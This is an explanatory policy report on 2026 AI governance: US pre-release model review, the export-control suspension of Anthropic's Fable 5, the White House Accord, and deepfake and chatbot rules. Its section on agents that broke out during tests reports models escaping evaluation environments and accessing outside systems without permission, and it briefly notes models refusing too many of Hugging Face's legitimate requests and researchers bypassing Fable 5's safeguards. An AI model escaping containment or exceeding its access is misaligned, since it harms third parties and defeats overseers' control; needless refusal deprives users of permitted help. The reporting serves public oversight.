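A draft order from May would have asked developers to give officials their models at least 90 days before public release and to give some critical infrastructure operators early access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump called off a planned signing that month because he worried that the order would weaken America's lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

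CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that industry figures and David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's chief AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft as too burdensome. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos. He had also secured the clause against licensing.

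The cut was effectively smaller for some models, because the draft's period ended at public release, while the final order's can end earlier, when trusted partners receive the model. If a developer gives a model to trusted partners on 1 April and releases it to the public on 1 June, the government would have received it by 3 March under the draft and could receive it on 2 March under the final order. If the developer instead releases the model directly to the public on 1 June, the government receives it on 2 May at the earliest, two months later than under the draft.

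Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the NSA's role but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". His complaint was fair on information sharing, since Biden's order had required developers to report their test results. The new order asks developers for much earlier access to the models themselves, but does not require them to give it.

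### The eighteen-day shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defending computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped red-team Fable's safeguards.

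Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and the government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

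The controls took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests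 from programmers.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports the government's claim that a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, attackers could have used other models to find them despite the shutdown. Anthropic based its reply on its own tests, however, and had a large commercial interest in the result. It also reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

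Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that a letter of this kind, unlike a licence application, did not need review by other departments. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. This is probably the better argument for the shutdown. Even if the reported weakness was minor, somebody may soon find a worse one, so defenders benefit from a head start.

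Export controls are still poorly suited to the job. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that they were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Anthropic's models stay on servers, often in the United States, and foreign customers only send them requests. Lawyers still dispute whether that counts as an export. The controls also protected Americans from only some attackers. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, a criminal with a US passport could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in an allied country lost access.

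### What "voluntary" means when the government can block a model

On 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked it to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had shown the government the model over the previous month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected to stagger the release, but had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners.

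OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after a 13-day restriction. According to Fortune (2026), it described its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks. It said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

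OpenAI consented two weeks after government action took a rival's best models off the market. It might have agreed anyway, but it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

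No law requires a developer to take part in the review, but a developer that refuses risks having the Commerce Department restrict its model by letter, with immediate effect and without published criteria. Section 3's clause against licensing does not prevent this, because the department's power over exports comes from another law.

This arrangement lets the government get cooperation without writing detailed rules and act quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous. For a developer, though, it can be harder to deal with than a binding rule. A company can prepare for a rule and challenge an official who misapplies it, but it can't do much of either when it doesn't know what officials regard as an unacceptable risk.

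Five Democratic senators made a similar case in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent to the administration on 3 August. They accepted that the security concerns might be real but objected to "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions. Their questions included which laws the administration would use, how it would distinguish a narrow weakness from an unacceptable risk, and how a company could challenge a decision. They wanted answers within 30 days and, eventually, a statute.

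The senators also warned that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. This is weak evidence because it reflects what investors expected, not what customers did. The concern is still plausible, because a hospital or bank that builds its software on an American model needs to know that the model will remain available.

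### A framework the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it did not publish the document. Many observers had expected to see it, because the order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework. An official said of unclassified documents, "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

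The next day, officials showed the final text to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so outsiders know its contents only from people describing it from memory. Sources told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said the text does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit who could use it and log their access. Several parts of the administration would take part instead of a single office.

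Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the tests more realistic, especially for safeguards, which developers often finish late. But developers will then learn of any serious problem when they have the least time to fix it.

The framework excludes open-weight models. One lobbyist told Axios that there was little point in inviting Chinese developers to submit theirs, because the scheme relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. But the exclusion apparently also covers American open-weight models, whose developers might well have agreed to a review. Testing before release also matters most for open-weight models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross supports American open-source AI and wants a "flexible" structure, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be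 spared US tests, sources say*. Voluntary testing of open-weight models would have been compatible with both aims.

By September, people involved still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would review the models. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model was more or less "you know what I mean". The final text also included no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release.

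On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but insisted on seeing the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a process known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September.

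The coalition's case is strong because it asked only for disclosure of who conducts the review, how long it lasts and what happens to the results. Publishing these details would give attackers nothing useful, and it would let the public see whether the promised reviews are taking place, which it cannot do now. Publishing the exact hacking tests, by contrast, would help developers train their models to pass them.

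### Agents that broke out during tests

In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had left the environments in which they were testing them.

During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's network without being told to. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too many of its requests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

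An evaluation of this kind gives a model software tools and something to attack, and uses barriers to keep it away from real targets. When the barriers fail, the test causes the harm it was meant to help prevent. Better tests for dangerous abilities therefore require better containment, and a government that asks developers for more testing should care how they run the tests.

The June order does not deal with this problem. The government's review covers the last weeks before a model goes to partners, but a developer may run internal evaluations months earlier. The framework also did not require anyone to tell the public about an escape. The known cases are those that companies noticed and chose to disclose, so the true number could be higher.

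Internal warnings may not be enough to make a company act. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The Accord's four layers

That same day, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

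The one-page text calls for four layers of control from each company. On 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates for the four layers, according to CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Date | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How effective the controls must be |
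| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who picks the auditor, and which standard applies |
| Board committee | Receive reports from those running and checking the controls, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the board does nothing |

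The Accord makes an important improvement on the June order by applying its controls during training as well as deployment. It also covers biological and chemical threats and models that enter systems in unintended ways. If such controls had been working at every signatory in the spring, some of the summer's escapes might not have happened.

The White House Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

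### What a serious outside audit would need

The external auditor is the Accord's only check from outside the company, and its value will depend on details that the signatories have not settled. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that third-party audits and similar duties depend on earlier steps that the proposal does not mention. The Accord has the same weakness, because its signatories must hire an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess.

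An auditor checking whether a developer's test environments contain its models would need the network logs from past evaluations, the model versions the company tested, and private conversations with the engineers who ran the tests. She would also need enough time to set up her own test, and permission to examine models that the company uses only internally, since the escapes happened before release. She would learn almost nothing from reading the company's policy and asking the finished model some questions.

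An auditor also needs a standard. Without one, two auditors could examine the same environment and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could hire whichever seemed more lenient. American public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors must follow standards that a regulator enforces. The Accord does not prevent a developer from choosing the auditor, writing the questions, limiting access and replacing anyone who reports too much.

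Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and it is up to that committee to act on them. Its members may take the findings seriously, partly because they could face lawsuits after an accident. But they also answer to shareholders, who may lose a lot of money if a flagship model launches three months late. An auditor who could also report serious problems to a government body would be harder to ignore.

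### The task force and its 120 days

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal government's personnel office. Sacks takes part from outside the government.

The task force has 120 days to report to the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline under the Accord. Media accounts of the task force's charter list cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation among its topics. The task force is also to consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government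 about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past safeguards. Such a requirement would close part of the gap that the summer's incidents exposed, although the government might not make the reports public.

Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, has said that the government won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he described a possible system in which independent auditors would report to company boards, and officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The Accord has no such system, and so far Kupor has only raised the idea in an interview. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord.

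Democrats doubted that it would achieve much. Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether the role included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Trump said the government could look for "BAD" with the existing criminal and civil justice system. Courts can punish a company after harm has occurred, such as a hospital losing its records. The prospect of a large damages award may also make developers more careful, but courts can do less about a model whose dangers only its developer knows.

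### The argument over mandatory review

In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said that the export controls the government had used against it met none of those conditions. Amodei has since called for mandatory reviews of both closed and open models.

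Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. It calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Unlike a review shortly before release, his plan would cover the period when the summer's escapes took place.

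Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and burden their competitors. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic sells access to closed models, and mandatory reviews of open ones would fall on rivals that give theirs away. A company with thousands of employees can also handle an inspection more easily than a start-up. A law could reduce this problem by covering only the most capable models or the largest developers, as California's does.

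Keeping the system voluntary has not removed the risk of capture either. The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump in September used the same phrase about his own framework, because the administration had shared it only with selected companies. Three of the largest developers commented on a draft that their smaller competitors never saw, whereas a legislative committee would have published the bill.

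Opponents also fear delay. Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. Kupor has warned that a broad slowdown in the United States would not stop its adversaries. These are good reasons not to write particular tests into a statute, but weaker objections to a law that requires an agency to test the strongest models and lets it choose the tests, much as the June order leaves the benchmark to the security agencies. Anthropic also faced a delay in June without such a law, losing 18 days of sales after it had launched.

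The worry about political misuse is harder to answer. When Trump signed the order, Warner said he would watch for signs that officials were using the tests to press companies into changing their products for partisan ends. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned against using the order to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons. Before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company was already in a dispute with the administration, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it.

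There is no public proof that the restriction was retaliation. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, also had to limit a model that month, and the administration says that Anthropic had refused a request to pause. But the letter gave so few reasons that outsiders cannot rule out retaliation. A legal power to block models would, at least on paper, give a vindictive president more power to punish a developer than a voluntary scheme does. But the same law could also require officials to give their reasons, apply one standard to every developer and defend their decisions in court. Officials did not have to meet any of these requirements before sending the letter.

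## Protecting people from deepfakes, harmful chatbots and other AI products

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but it almost unanimously passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes (AI-made sexual images of real people). The Senate approved it without opposition in February 2025, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, according to My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act*. Other governments have also found it easier to make binding rules for AI products on sale than for the frontier models behind many of them.

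### From pledges to a federal crime

The United States began with voluntary promises, as it had with frontier models. In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from sexual abuse images. All except Common Crawl, which supplies data but doesn't build models, also promised to stress-test their models against producing such images. The same five promised to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", according to the White House (2024).

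These promises applied while a company was designing and training a model. That is a good time to act, because a model trained on few nude images is worse at making them. But xAI, whose chatbot Grok caused a scandal over such images sixteen months later, did not sign. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told The 19th (2024) that voluntary commitments can let companies set the standards by which they are then judged.

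President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake but neither publishes it nor threatens to.

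Platforms have a separate duty to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a signed request from the victim, who must say where the image is and why she believes it is non-consensual. They must also make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", but the victim may have to send another request if someone crops the picture and posts it again.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also asked the companies to consider hashing, which gives a removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. The Act doesn't require hashing (Mondaq, *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, 2026).

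Breaches should be easy to prove. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to Take It Down* notes that officials can check whether a platform has posted the required notice, and that one valid request for an image that is still online is enough to show a violation.

Within days, the FTC also warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to the FTC (2026), the services appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The Act contains no general ban on selling such tools, so a service could presumably satisfy this complaint by adding a request form and answering requests within two days. As of early December, the FTC does not seem to have sued anyone over the removal duty.

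Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the law. On 8 September 2026, a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio to 15 years in prison, the first sentence for someone convicted under the Act. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). Those crimes probably account for most of the sentence, since the Act's maximum for publishing a fake is two years for an adult victim and three for a child. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

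### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could post a photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images (Eunews, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse (Vergnolle, 2026). The nonprofit extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in swimwear as well as nudes, so the totals are rough and include many images that would be legal to publish.

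Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. On 14 October, it announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it must first issue a provisional view and let X respond. The European Commission's inquiry under the Digital Services Act was also undecided in early December. That act obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X's risk reports had never assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle, and a proper assessment could have caught the problem before any user did.

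Ofcom could investigate images made or shared on X, but not those created in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. It still persuaded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, to block the app from generating images of real people in revealing clothes, and later secured limits on pornography for British users. Informal pressure worked faster than the formal investigation, though it depended on the company's cooperation. Announced restrictions also need checking. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

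X blamed users for the scandal, and police have arrested several for making child abuse images with Grok. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026) describes how victims have sued xAI and xAI has sued a user. Users bear responsibility for what they ask for, but no police force can investigate millions of images, and a single change to Grok could have prevented most of them.

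In Britain, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024. In 2025, Parliament also made it a crime to create one, but that offence took effect only in February 2026, after the worst of the Grok episode. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop such images from spreading.

### The EU bans the tools

At first, the European Commission saw no need for a new ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, above all the Digital Services Act, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Parliament disagreed. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped design the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that instead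 of reprimanding platforms, lawmakers should "tackle the technology behind it and ban it."

The AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not market AI systems meant to create child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, or systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Using AI for these purposes is also banned.

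The requirement for safety measures matters most for products like Grok, which have many legitimate uses. Suppose a classmate turns a student's holiday photograph into a fake nude and posts it. The American removal duty helps her after she finds the picture. Under the European ban, the company should have made its product refuse such requests before putting it on sale.

| Rule | Who must act | When | Maximum penalty |
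|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | While building a model | None |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms | Within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms | When assessing risks and when handling reports | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| EU ban | Makers and users of AI systems | Before sale and during use | €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover |

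The figures for maximum fines come from the FTC, Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The European ban has the strictest wording of the four, but it started badly. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the required regulators, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so developers can't yet be sure which safety measures count as reasonable.

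On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services. This is a sensible place to start. People had downloaded such apps 483 million times from various app stores by April 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), and a few app stores are much easier to supervise than hundreds of small developers abroad.

### Chatbots and children

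A deepfake usually harms someone who never used the product, whereas the person at risk from a chatbot is often its user. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The next month, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they limit children's use. The agency used its power to study industries, so the inquiry can inform a later case or law but cannot itself penalise a company for a worrying answer.

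California went further with Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots. Companies must publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. These duties mostly concern design, and they leave a gap because a company that never asks users' ages may not know which of them are children.

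The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would close that gap by requiring age checks and barring minors from AI companions. China's safety assessment for companion services comes earlier, before launch. The EU has a lighter rule, which requires chatbots launched since 2 August 2026 to disclose that they are AI, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Disclosure may protect an adult from deception, but a lonely 13-year-old can know that a companion is a machine and still follow its advice.

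Britain has used persuasion. After talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ministers' new powers under the Crime and Policing Act could also help close the legal gap on chatbots.

Regulators have issued few fines. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks. Ofcom enforces age checks on pornography, which British law clearly covers. In September 2026, it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site then introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

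### What surveys can show about harm

The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025 for its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. About a third of those who had used one reported feeling uncomfortable with something it had said or done.

These surveys are much weaker evidence about cause. If teenagers who talk to an AI companion every day are lonelier than others, the companion may have replaced their friends, or they may have turned to it because they had few friends. Trouble at home could also cause both the loneliness and the daily use. A larger sample makes the percentages more precise but doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers need to follow the same teenagers over time or, better, randomly assign some of them to use the companion less.

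*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that longer use caused the loneliness. It also included no children.

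Lawmakers can act on the worst cases before settling this question, because anyone can check whether a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager a helpline number or a suicide method. The uncertainty matters more for a complete ban on companion chatbots for minors, which would also affect teenagers who are helped or unharmed by them.

### Scam adverts and unfair loans

Governments can often apply existing laws to AI. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to deal properly with millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly got rich from an investment. The Digital Services Act requires Meta to assess such risks every year, and Meta named scam adverts in each of its first four reports. But the Commission says the risk stayed largely the same, according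 to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026).

Meta rejects the findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures don't show how many adverts Meta missed. Meta can now respond, and the Commission has not fined it. By then the Commission had fined only two companies under this law, X (€120 million) and Temu (€200 million), according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. The FTC is at an earlier stage and has asked for comments on whether American platforms should have to vet adverts that impersonate businesses and government agencies, Foster (2026) reports in *The FTC wants comments by Nov. 30*.

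Unfair automated decisions are harder to spot, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the software reached its result. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that the company's AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because one model considered the average default rate at an applicant's college. She relied on existing consumer protection and fair-lending laws, and Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair results. Borrowers would have benefited more if Earnest had tested the models before using them, which the EU's postponed high-risk duties aim to ensure.

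### Why lawmakers agree more easily here

Disputes about frontier models are often about forecasts of harm, but sexual deepfakes have already harmed people, and the victims can testify. The Take It Down Act grew out of fake nudes that high-school students made of their classmates in 2023, and the victims' families spoke at a congressional hearing the following June, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025). Both parties and the First Lady, Melania Trump, supported the law.

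The rules also involve comparatively few trade-offs. Legislators may worry that delaying a frontier model would mean losing a race with China, but removing fake nudes from a platform carries no such strategic risk. Members of the European Parliament backed the package containing the nudification ban by 101 votes to 9 in committee. The package also postponed other AI rules, which may be the main reason some members voted for it.

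### Over-removal, privacy and free expression

Critics of the Take It Down Act mostly accept its aim but fear that platforms will delete lawful material. Miers calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 20 other organisations also object to how Congress wrote it, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*.

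Platforms' incentives support this worry. The Act protects them from being sued for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk a penalty of up to $53,088 for leaving an unlawful one online. Even if a reported picture has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being unlawful, keeping it could cost about $531 on average at the maximum penalty, while deleting it costs almost nothing. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but does not appear in the removal duty, so a social network could have to delete a picture that a newspaper lawfully published.

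Defenders can reply that a fake nude may spread through a school within hours, while a wrongly deleted picture can usually be restored. The Act also protects a platform only if the unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts, and it requires a signed request. On balance, the short deadline seems justified, but Congress could have added a way to appeal and a penalty for false requests, both of which American copyright law has.

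The privacy objections concern encrypted messages and age checks. The Act exempts email but has no explicit exemption for private messaging, so a service that cannot read its users' messages might weaken its encryption to comply. The wording is somewhat reassuring because it covers only services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and it requires only reasonable compliance. Age checks are harder to defend because adults must also prove their age, often with an identity document or a face scan. A law can limit the damage by requiring companies to delete this data immediately, although users would have to trust that they did.

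Bans on the tools themselves raise a constitutional problem in the United States. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Grok's images but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The EU's ban is narrower, covering realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child abuse material. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), some victims' advocates think it is too narrow because victims have to show they are identifiable, and one researcher would make whoever created or shared an image prove consent.

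American courts also consider whether there is a real victim. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-generated child abuse images if they depict no real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing such images.

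## Governments using AI to protect the public

The rules on deepfakes and chatbots leave most of the work to companies, but a government that promises to protect people with AI must rely on its own agencies. A mistake by their software can cost someone a benefit payment or lead to a wrongful arrest. The United States has made its most detailed promise of this kind in cyber defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary of the June 2026 order, gives the goal as ensuring that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly to defeat any and all threats".

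### What section 2 of the June order requires

Section 3 of the order concerns early government access to the models most capable of hacking. Section 2 requires agencies to defend computer systems, mostly within 30 days. According to the White House text, the Pentagon had to prioritize defending its own networks, the budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws, and the personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring routes for security specialists.

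The tasks that matter most to the public went to the Treasury and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help others, such as state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities, get security tools. The Treasury had to work with industry and other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.

CISA issued its directive on 10 June, eight days after the order. CISA (2026) tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let low-risk ones wait. The urgency depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. In some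 cases, agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before they installed the patch.

Agencies must obey this directive, which makes it the firmest part of section 2. But they have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov, so their compliance can't be tested until 7 December 2026. An earlier directive required agencies to report their progress on fixing flaws that attackers were already using, but did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

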